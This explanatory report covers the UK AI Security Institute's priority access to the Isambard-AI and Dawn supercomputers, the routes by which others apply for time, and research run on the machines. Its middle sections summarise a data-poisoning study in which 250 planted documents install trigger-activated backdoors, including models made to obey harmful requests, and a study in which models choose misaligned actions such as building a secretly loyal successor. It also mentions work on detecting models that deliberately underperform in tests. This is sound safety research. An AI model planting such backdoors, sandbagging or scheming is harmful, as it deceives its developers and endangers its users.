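# UK public supercomputers for AI safety: the AI Security Institute's access to Isambard-AI and Dawn

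## The institute, the supercomputers and the promise of priority access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models and looks for ways to make them safer. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it on 2 November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government announced the institute's present name on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. At the launch, ministers promised the institute "priority access" to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded computing service built around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Ministers did not define the phrase in any of the statements that used it.

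The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists its three functions as evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, it might measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, or whether the model deceives the people supervising it. The institute is not a regulator, and it neither certifies systems as safe nor has a say in whether companies release them. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their public release.

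In the founding paper, ministers said they made the promise because evaluations and safety research both depend on access to compute (processing power).

### The machines, and how to count time on them

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, leads on the AI Research Resource (AIRR) for the government. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* described a single service for public researchers, academics and industry, with a software layer joining the two sites. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the list of the world's most powerful supercomputers and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

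AIRR awards time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so a job that keeps 100 chips busy for ten hours costs 1,000 GPU-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, which sets a hard ceiling on what Isambard-AI can supply:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47,724,480, or about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year.

The real supply is lower, because maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs take up some of the hours. One per cent of the ceiling is roughly 477,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 54 chips running day and night for a year. Dawn's ceiling, calculated the same way, is just under 9 million GPU-hours, but an hour on one of its Intel chips does not yield the same amount of work as an hour on a GH200, so adding the two totals is not very meaningful. AISI's entitlement must be some fraction of these numbers, but the government has not published a figure.

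### What ministers promised in November 2023

The UK government first promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, rather than AISI, priority access. It did so in *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, a press release of 1 November 2023 that also announced Dawn and the tripling of AIRR's budget from £100 million to £300 million. As worded, the release gave AISI a weaker entitlement than the Taskforce, saying only that AIRR would "support" its work.

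A day later, ministers announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the Taskforce would become the institute. They also changed the order of access, now promising the institute priority access to the supercomputers.

The switch from the Taskforce to AISI made little difference to priority access, because the same researchers kept their claim on the computers under a new name. The Taskforce had three jobs: researching AI risks, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and building up the country's AI capabilities. Only the risk research passed to AISI, while the other two stayed in the department as policy work. The release of 1 November, a day before the switch, had already tied priority access to the Taskforce's work on risks, with bioweapons and cyberattacks as examples.

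It is harder to say which machines the promise covered. On 1 November ministers offered priority on "the connected computing tools", meaning both machines. On 2 November they mentioned Isambard-AI and Dawn, then promised priority access to "this cutting-edge supercomputer", in the singular. They used a third wording in the founding paper, a command paper (CP 960) formally presented to Parliament. There they promised the institute priority access to compute provided by AIRR, then named only Isambard-AI.

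The command paper's promise of priority access for AISI is better read as covering both Isambard-AI and Dawn, because the promise attaches to AIRR and Dawn is part of AIRR. A strict reading could limit the priority to Isambard-AI in Bristol, but the wording that allows this reading is probably a result of timing. The government had announced Isambard-AI in September and Dawn only the day before the paper, and elsewhere in the paper it described Isambard-AI as if it were the whole of AIRR. UKRI also wrote of priority access to AIRR as a whole, though it named the Taskforce as the beneficiary.

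A command paper carries more weight than a press release, but it is a statement of policy and gives AISI no legal right to any computing time. The paper also uses "priority access" to describe a pledge by leading AI companies to let the Taskforce examine their models, and it does not define the term in either case.

Most of the people who would have to honour the promise were in Bristol, where the university built and operates Isambard-AI under a government grant. The grant's project description, published as Isambard's *Schedule 4*, covers October 2023 to December 2029, with an option to extend by a year. It provides for 168 chips in a first phase and approximately 5,300 in a second, which is consistent with the finished machine's total of 5,448. One purpose of the grant is "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The intended users include universities,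 non-profit research organisations and public bodies, among them the "AI Frontier Taskforce", evidently the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The schedule contains no priority clause. It doesn't reserve hours for the Taskforce, set any rule about queues or give the Taskforce a right to displace anybody else.

That absence is suggestive, but I would not lean on it heavily.

The schedule is one attachment to a longer grant offer letter. Terms on access could be elsewhere in that letter, or in the agreement of 23 October 2023 between UKRI and its sponsor body under which the Treasury provided the money. The grant also began in October, before ministers had announced any priority. The schedule does show that AI safety was a stated purpose of Bristol's funding from the start, and that the government included the Taskforce as a user.

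### The dedicated track of 2025

Isambard-AI formally launched in July 2025. That month, the government restated the institute's entitlement in different terms in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a ten-point plan for public and private computing. In Action 5, it promised to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

Under the roadmap's allocation model, most AIRR users have to apply. A general track offers shorter awards to academics, companies and public bodies, and a second track runs themed calls for scientific missions such as fusion or medical research. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit each get their own track, outside those competitions. The roadmap lists AISI's uses as evaluating foundation models (large general-purpose models), red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and analysing risks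 from the most advanced AI. It also calls for reliable computing "embedded within trusted environments", presumably because some of this work is sensitive.

AISI also gained the right to allocate its own capacity according to its operational needs, mission and delivery plans. This may be the most practical part of Action 5, because AISI can move computing time between projects without showing confidential security tests to outside reviewers. If it had only a promise of priority, someone outside the institute would still have to decide which of its requests went first and how far ahead of everyone else's.

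Action 5, however, doesn't specify a percentage, a number of chips or GPU-hours, or a starting date. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, noted the new allocations for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit and commented that "more detail is needed". The omission matters more because the government plans to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). A dedicated track could mean a fixed percentage of AIRR, in which case AISI's capacity would grow twentyfold along with the service, or a fixed block of chips, in which case its share would shrink to a twentieth of what it was.

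### What "priority" could mean

Researchers submit jobs to a shared supercomputer, specifying how many chips each job needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler starts each job when enough chips are free. Priority can be applied at several points in this process, and the effects on AISI and other users differ greatly depending on which point is chosen.

The mildest form of priority access is a better place in the queue. AISI's job would start ahead of others that were waiting, but only after the jobs already running had finished, so this helps only when there is a queue. Salmon reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, found capacity sufficient to meet demand during the period it studied, although newer allocations, particularly the Sovereign AI Unit's, had begun to press against the limit. A place at the front may therefore have helped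 AISI little in AIRR's early life, but it would help more now.

With a reserved share, the operators set aside a fixed number of chips or GPU-hours for AISI, regardless of demand from other users. AISI could then plan months of work around it. However, the reserved chips would sit idle whenever the institute had nothing to run, unless the operators lent them out. Ten per cent of Isambard-AI, to take an arbitrary figure, would be about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year.

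The strongest form of priority access is pre-emption, in which the scheduler stops someone else's job to make room. The stopped job later resumes from its last saved state, or starts again from the beginning if its owner saved nothing. An institute facing an urgent security question might well want this, but other users would dislike it.

The 2023 wording is compatible with all of these, though in ordinary English it suggests priority in the queue. Action 5 supports a reserved share of unknown size. Neither gives AISI a right to interrupt other users' jobs. The closest provision is a general principle in the roadmap, "acting fast in times of crisis", under which the government will use AIRR to respond to urgent needs such as public health threats and security scenarios. A serious AI incident could presumably qualify, but the principle concerns the government's management of AIRR as a whole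 and does not specify whose jobs would stop.

### The £1.5 billion claim

On its website in June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". That programme was a 2023 plan to build an exascale computer in Edinburgh, one that can perform a billion billion calculations a second.

The institute gives no breakdown of the figure, but the funding history suggests where it came from. In the Autumn Statement of November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park announcements, the Conservative government added £500 million for AI computing to the £300 million already announced for AIRR. The planned Edinburgh supercomputer accounted for another £800 million. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved both the £500 million and the £800 million, saying its predecessor had never budgeted for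 them. Labour returned to both projects in 2025, with more than £1 billion to expand AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

| Position after | AIRR | Edinburgh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | £300m | £800m | £1.1bn |
| Autumn Statement, November 2023 | £800m | £800m | £1.6bn |
| Cuts of August 2024 | £300m | none | £300m |
| Compute Roadmap, July 2025 | over £1.3bn | up to £750m | about £2bn |

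"More than £1.5 billion" was a fair description of planned spending at the end of 2023. For most of the year after August 2024, the figure included machines that the government had no plans to pay for. The total has since risen back above £1.5 billion, so the claim is true again on paper.

It is still a generous description of what AISI can use. Most of the money is for machines that do not exist yet. Under the roadmap, the Edinburgh computer comes online in 2027, and annual investment in public computing is still rising in 2029. Salmon puts the first stage of AIRR (Isambard-AI and Dawn) at £250 million, less than the £300 million announced in 2023. On either figure, that is at most a fifth of the advertised sum.

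The promises of November 2023 and the allocation model that includes Action 5 both concern AIRR. Neither extends AISI's priority to the Edinburgh machine, and without that machine the commitments come to around £1.3 billion. The price of a shared computer is also a poor guide to how much time one user gets on it, because a user with one per cent of Isambard-AI and a user with half of it could both advertise access to the same £225 million machine.

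### Who is responsible now

Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held both AISI and AIRR policy, so one secretary of state could settle any dispute between them over machine time. Andy Burnham ended that arrangement within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. He merged DSIT with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The merged body is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of DSIT had still not been reassigned.

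AIRR appears to have moved to BIST, which published the London Economics evaluation in November 2026 and commissioned a separate study of future demand for AI computing. The two universities still operate the machines.

It is less clear which department AISI now belongs to. The web page on which its directors posted a letter at the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still lists the institute under DSIT, which no longer exists. A September letter from Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, is better evidence. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. He copied the letter to the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan,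 and gave Narayan's departments as the Cabinet Office and BIST. AISI is therefore probably in one of those two. If it is in the Cabinet Office, the promise of computer time is now between two departments, and resolving a dispute over it would require two sets of ministers to agree.

AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and he read two passages of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. In one passage, AISI warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. In the other, it wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Neither passage mentions the institute's own access to computers, so computing does not seem to have been its main concern. But Burnham chose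 both passages from a four-page letter, and a prime minister would be unlikely to read out a request for more machine time.

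## What the AI Security Institute has run on the machines

### When the machines opened

Most of the computing power to which ministers promised AISI priority access in November 2023 did not exist for another twenty months. The ministers had said both machines would be running from summer 2024. The team building Isambard-AI expected a first phase of 168 chips to enter full service that summer and the other 5,280 to follow by the end of the year (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). The prefabricated data centre for phase 1 arrived on 11 March 2024, and the team had the chips running 15 days later. The complete machine opened in July 2025, about a year after the ministers' date and about seven months after the team's.

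Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the capacity at three dates in a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*:

| Date | Isambard-AI (Nvidia chips) | Dawn (Intel chips) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | under construction | about 400, limited early access |
| July 2025 | about 5,448 | about 1,024 |
| April 2026 | about 5,448 | about 1,024 |

Isambard-AI as a whole was still under construction in 2024, but about 200 people used phase 1 that year, on more than 20 projects, three of them AISI's. AISI therefore got access in the promised year, but only to phase 1, whose 168 chips made up 3 per cent of the full machine. Those chips could supply at most 1.5 million GPU-hours a year across all users. The project count is a poor guide to AISI's share of those hours, because one big training run can use more time than a dozen small projects.

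### AISI's account of its use

AISI described its use of Isambard-AI at a two-day conference in Bristol in March 2026. The draft programme, Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026), includes an abstract for a talk by AISI's Jason Gwartz. According to the abstract, AISI has used the machine since the earliest pilots, as "a critical part of our AI safety research". Its jobs range from day-to-day interactive coding to large-scale training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). AI coding agents have sped up the work, according to the abstract.

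The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) gives this account in much the same words, so it probably draws on the abstract and does little to confirm it.

How much "priority" helps depends on the mix of jobs. A training run can wait overnight for its chips, but someone writing and testing code wants a chip within minutes and may leave it idle while thinking. A reserved share suits the coder much better than a good place in a queue. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI for both kinds of use.

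Gwartz's abstract contains no figures, such as GPU-hours or the number of staff or jobs, and does not list the resulting papers. At the same conference, AISI also presented research on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests, but the published paper does not credit Isambard-AI.

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) is the best starting point for named studies. It features ten of about 1,000 projects, including two that involve AISI. One is about corrupting a model's training data, and the other is about what models learn from stories about AI. The papers on both projects give a more complicated account than Bristol does of who did the work and where.

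### The data-poisoning study

AI companies train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could therefore plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers call this attack data poisoning. In earlier work, researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1 per cent of their training data is too much text to plant in practice.

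Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong, at least for the models they trained. The team came mainly from the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study was the largest on data poisoning up to then, according to AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

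They trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Each model read about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, which is a standard ratio for efficient training. The largest therefore read 260 billion tokens. The two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half and on double the standard amount, which makes eight combinations of size and data. The team trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every run three times with different random seeds:

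8 combinations × 3 doses × 3 seeds = 72 models.

The crude backdoor was supposed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked about as well on the 13-billion-parameter model as on the 600-million-parameter one, although the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the larger model's training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent of the smaller model's.

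Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the team resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack's success.

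This is good evidence that attackers and defenders should think about the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. It is much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and a more complicated behaviour than gibberish might need more documents. More importantly, after pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from raw text), companies train the model further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In a limited test, the pretraining backdoors did not survive that further training. Extra training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an attack that works from end to end. They also cite earlier research in which backdoors persisted more in larger models, although those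 researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

Probably less of this work ran on Isambard-AI than the publicity suggests. Souly and colleagues credit Baskerville, a computing service at the University of Birmingham, with the Pythia experiments, but they thank Isambard-AI without specifying any experiment. According to the contributions statement, Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, and AISI's Alexandra Souly ran most of the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo can only have run on OpenAI's servers, which leaves the Llama fine-tuning as the part most likely to have run on Isambard-AI.

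The 72 models may have run there too, since an Anthropic researcher could use a British machine in a joint project, but they could equally have run on Anthropic's computers. The finding about 250 documents comes from those models, yet the University of Bristol attributes it to "the study using Isambard-AI". Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior official at the government's science department, also discussed the study at London Tech Week in June 2026 as an example of AISI's work on the machine.

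### The study of how AI is depicted

Bristol's other AISI story is about whether science fiction can make AI misaligned, meaning inclined to act against what its developers and users want. The university doesn't give the paper's title, but the lead organisation, the named researcher and the findings all match *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026).

It is only loosely an AISI study. Geodesic Research, a small group linked to Meridian Cambridge, led it, and one of the six authors, David Demitri Africa, works at AISI. The host of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node* podcast still introduced it as a project from the institute.

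Language models read a great deal about AI during training, and much of it is about AI going wrong. Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether a model picks up expectations about its own behaviour from this material. To find out, they compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens and differing only in what it read about AI:

- an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary web text;
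- a filtered model, for which they removed most discussion of AI (about 9 per cent of the main training documents);
- a model with extra documents about AIs behaving badly, amounting to roughly 1 per cent of the text;
- a model with the same amount of extra text about AIs behaving well in difficult situations.

The extra documents were synthetic: other AI models wrote them, in the form of news articles, research papers, stories and so on. The test was a set of 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In a typical example, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503, to check whether any effect carried over to situations the models had not read about. The figures are the share of misaligned choices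 before any safety training:

| Model | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over and lasted through later training. After all four models had gone through the same later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Adding them also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

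The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising misaligned choices by six points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the held-back ones. After the later training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the unfiltered one. These results fit poorly with the popular account of the study. On the podcast, Emma Hindley, the government's deputy director for public compute, said that showing a model the Terminator as an example makes it less cooperative. The filtered model is stronger evidence for that idea, since training on less text about AI made it behave better, but removing existing text is a different experiment from adding stories about bad AI.

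Each model was also trained only once, because more runs would have cost too much, so a difference as small as 45 versus 51 per cent could be chance. A model that picks the right one of two written options in a one-paragraph scenario may behave differently over hours of work with real tools, and models of this size are too weak to be tested on such work. The good examples did not help with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

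Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard, and Lindley Lentati and the group Cambridge Inference for other computing support. They do not say whose computing each run used.

### A follow-up on AISI's time

AISI's role is clearer in a later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which credits AISI with granting the team access to Isambard-AI. Africa is again the AISI co-author. So AISI has let an outside group use the machine, which is consistent with the right it has had since 2025 to allocate its own capacity.

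Training data often mixes useful skills with bad habits, and developers cannot always separate them. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a special context, marked by an invented word. They then trained it to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice in that context, and tested it without the word.

On a model with 120 billion parameters this partly worked. Misaligned answers fell from 49 to 21 per cent on questions like those in the training data, and from 41 to 17 per cent on a wider set of tests. But a simpler method, telling the model in plain English during training that it was supposed to give harmful advice, did better on the first measure and about as well on the second. The new technique was unreliable at 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results at 550 billion. The harmful behaviour could also return without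 the invented word. When the researchers told the 120-billion model only that it was in "quarantine mode", its rate of dangerous advice went back up to 51 per cent. Overall this is close to a negative result, which is useful to know for anyone considering the method.

### How much machine time this adds up to

Bristol lists GPU-hours for several of its ten showcase projects, including more than 500,000 for a University College London team training models in Welsh and other British languages, and a million for a company working on dementia. It lists none for the two AISI projects, but the papers contain enough detail for a rough estimate.

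Tice and colleagues say each full training run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each GH200 chip in Isambard-AI contains an H100, so a run would use about 0.04 per cent of the GPU-hours the machine could supply in a year. In principle, all of Isambard-AI could finish a run in under four hours, while Phase 1 alone would have needed five days.

The cost of training grows roughly in line with parameters multiplied by tokens. On that rule the 72 poisoned models together come to about 11 runs of the same size:

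11 × 20,000 = 220,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.5 per cent of a year's ceiling.

Almost three-quarters of that went on the nine largest models. The estimate assumes that both teams used their chips equally efficiently, so it could easily be off by half. Even so, if every full training run in both studies had used Isambard-AI, the total would probably be under 1 per cent of what the machine can supply in a year. AISI's share can't be estimated from this total, which leaves out the O'Brien experiments, the daily coding and AISI's unpublished work, which may well be the largest part for a security body.

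### Dawn and its replacement

All of AISI's known work on AIRR was done on Isambard-AI, in Bristol. Neither the data-poisoning team nor Tice and colleagues credit Dawn, and Gwartz's abstract is about Isambard-AI alone. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* describes how companies and researchers can apply for time, and does not mention AISI. The institute may have used Dawn without publicising it, but it may not have bothered, because most research code for language models is written for Nvidia chips and adapting it to Dawn's Intel chips takes work.

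Dawn seems to be being phased out. Narayan confirmed that it was still operating in April 2026. In June, Cambridge launched Zenith, which Dell built with AMD for £36 million. Hazell describes Zenith as the upgrade to Dawn, with roughly six times its performance. The government's page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as the available machines, but not Dawn. Dawn was still on the list of the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, so Cambridge may be keeping it running for existing users, but new applicants will probably get Zenith. AISI's priority should carry over to Zenith, which is now part of AIRR.

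## How outside safety researchers and other public bodies get time

AISI decides how to use its share of AIRR. Safety researchers at universities, charities and other public bodies have to apply, usually to UKRI, and compete with projects in areas such as medicine, fusion and Welsh-language models. In a written answer for the government in February 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra described AIRR as free for scientists, public sector organisations, start-ups and small firms. Successful applicants get GPU-hours but no money, so they have to fund their salaries from another source.

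### The routes and their sizes

Outside safety researchers and other public bodies have had five main routes to computing time. The government describes the three smaller ones in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and the two larger ones in *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) and *AI open access call*. The percentages below show the largest possible award as a share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum of 47.7 million GPU-hours.

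| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Largest award, share of ceiling | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | up to 10,000, within 3 months | 0.02% | open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | up to 20,000, within 3 months | 0.04% | open |
| Innovator | Larger teams from universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000, within 6 months | 0.3% | closed January 2026 |
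| AI for Science | Universities, research organisations, charities and companies | 200,000 to 1 million | 2.1% | closed December 2025 |
| AI Open Access | Researchers and developers in universities, industry, the public sector and elsewhere | 50,000 to 1.4 million, over 6 or 12 months | 2.9% | closed July 2026 |

A full Gateway award would keep four or five chips running for three months. The largest Open Access award would keep 160 chips running for a year:

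1,400,000 ÷ 47,724,480 = 0.029, or about 3 per cent of the ceiling.

The government set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours for the whole Open Access call, about 17 per cent of the ceiling. That is enough for five of the largest awards or 160 of the smallest.

Only Gateway and Rapid Access are open now, and the government's *AI Research Resource* page still links to guidance only for those two. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* says Open Access has fixed deadlines, which suggests another round, but the government gave no date for one when it updated the call in September. Innovator seems to have been absorbed into Open Access, which has the same 50,000 GPU-hour minimum and now covers Innovator's topics.

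According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of the delivery team gives each Gateway application a light review, and the team then sorts applications into three tiers. Every fortnight it allocates the available hours, starting with the top tier. If there are not enough hours, it allocates them partly by lottery. People who have never used AIRR get priority. The process should take about a month, which is quick for a research grant. A project that has used more than 90 per cent of its hours can ask once for another 50 per cent, so a university researcher applying today can get at most 15,000 GPU-hours.

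Open Access also used a partial lottery, but only after applicants had reviewed each other's proposals. Each applicant reviewed up to five, and anyone who missed the review deadline had their own proposal rejected. Academic projects needed a leader at lecturer level or above, so most junior researchers could not lead one. Gateway only requires the leader to have a contract that outlasts the project, and research software engineers qualify.

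UKRI requires companies and other non-academic organisations to cover part of a project's cost. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the computer time can make up at most 70 per cent of the project's total cost. For a large one doing experimental development, the limit on Gateway is 25 per cent. Only research organisations can apply to do fundamental research. As worded, these rules would apply to a safety non-profit without research status, and probably to a regulator or a local council too. These bodies could still apply, but they would have to present their work as a feasibility study or industrial research and show that they were paying their share.

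### AI safety in the calls

In January 2025, UKRI asked for the first time who might want to use the machines. Its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025) gave three examples of suitable projects, one of which was basic AI research "such as in AI safety or novel architectures".

The next call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, was open from 30 June to 7 July 2025, and only to research groups in universities and public sector research organisations. The priorities were fundamental AI research (especially "embodied" AI, such as robots), biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. A group studying how models deceive their supervisors could have applied under fundamental research, and a group studying AI-assisted cyberattacks under national security. Either would have needed to show that it had already done frontier AI research on GPUs, and that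 a lack of computing power rather than expertise was holding it back.

By November 2025 the government's lists no longer included safety. For the AI for Science call, it listed materials, fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies, along with AI-driven scientific discovery in general. It kept essentially the same list for Open Access. Assessors for both calls also considered "ethical or responsible research and innovation", but that criterion concerns how a team conducts its project, so it gives a study of AI safety no obvious advantage.

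Of the routes still open, Gateway comes closest to covering safety research. UKRI's example topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and algorithms that can explain their decisions, both of which are recognisably safety research. But assessors also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities. A safety group would have to rely on those other priorities or argue for a link to something like defence.

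The omission is strange, because AI safety is one of the stated purposes of Bristol's grant for Isambard-AI. The contract notice for the government's evaluation of AIRR, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, also lists "safer AI" among the policy objectives. The most likely explanation is that officials thought AISI's dedicated track covered safety, and designed the large public calls around science. That division is defensible if outsiders can get onto AISI's track.

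### A university group with a safety study

Suppose a university group wants to repeat Tice and colleagues' study of how AI is depicted, with its four models at about 20,000 GPU-hours each. Training each model once would take 80,000 GPU-hours. To find out which differences were due to chance, the group would want to train each one three times:

4 models × 3 repeats × 20,000 = 240,000 GPU-hours, or 0.5 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly ceiling.

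A Gateway award would cover half of one run. UKRI lets researchers apply as often as they like but requires each project to stand alone, so the group could not split the study into a couple of dozen applications. Rapid Access is for small organisations developing a product.

Innovator would have suited the 80,000-hour version well, since it covered new algorithms and was large enough, but it has been closed since January. AI for Science would have been large enough for the 240,000-hour version, and Open Access would have been large enough for either. For both schemes, the group would have had to describe a safety study as AI for scientific discovery. This could have worked on Open Access, where that heading included "development of novel algorithms and software tools" and the list was not exhaustive. But fit with the priority areas was one of the criteria, and the proposal would have competed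 with projects that fitted them more clearly.

The group could do useful work on Gateway with smaller models. Scaling down by parameters and tokens suggests that training a 2-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens would take around 420 GPU-hours. Training nine such models, enough to test three doses of poisoned data three times each, would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. However, the results may not hold for larger models, and that is often what safety researchers most want to know.

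Outside researchers can get time by working with AISI, though this route is limited. The research group Geodesic got time for the study of invented words this way, which let it avoid the lottery, the list of priority areas and the wait for the next deadline. But there appears to be no public form for requesting time on AISI's track, and every known joint paper has an AISI co-author. This suggests that outsiders get time by finding someone at AISI who wants to work on the same question. That would be harder for a group without contacts there, or one whose research might embarrass AISI.

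It is difficult to say how many independent safety projects have received time through the open calls. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* lists making AI systems safer and more secure among Isambard-AI's uses. Its companion article, *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, describes only two safety projects, both involving AISI.

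### Who else wants the time

The Sovereign AI Unit's companies are probably the largest new claim on Isambard-AI. Each company that the unit backs can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, a hundred times the Gateway limit, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The unit announced computing time for six start-ups in its first group:

- Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology and disease;
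- Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run;
- Cosine, which sells a coding assistant;
- Cursive, which builds AI for real-time online content;
- Odyssey, which builds models that predict how the world behaves;
- Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes.

If all six used the maximum within a year, they would use 6 million GPU-hours, or nearly 13 per cent of the ceiling. That is three-quarters of what the government offered to all Open Access applicants combined. Judging by the university's descriptions, none of the six is a safety company.

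Under the terms of the Open Access call, UKRI and the business department can also pause a project to make way for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", giving as much notice as possible and helping to reschedule it. This is the closest AIRR's published rules come to pre-emption. The terms do not mention AISI. An urgent AISI investigation could plausibly qualify, but UKRI and the department would decide.

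The University of Bristol reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI was oversubscribed in the machine's first year, when more than 4,000 people used it. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said growth had exceeded the centre's expectations. The university does not give success rates, so it is unclear whether applicants asked for slightly more time than was available or ten times as much. The university also has an interest in demand looking high because it is already planning Isambard-AI's successor.

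Renting computers from private companies is a partial remedy. In July 2026 the government ran a pilot, *Cloud access call*, that offered up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing per project. The call was open for a week. A safety start-up could have applied, but university groups were not eligible.

### What the evaluation found

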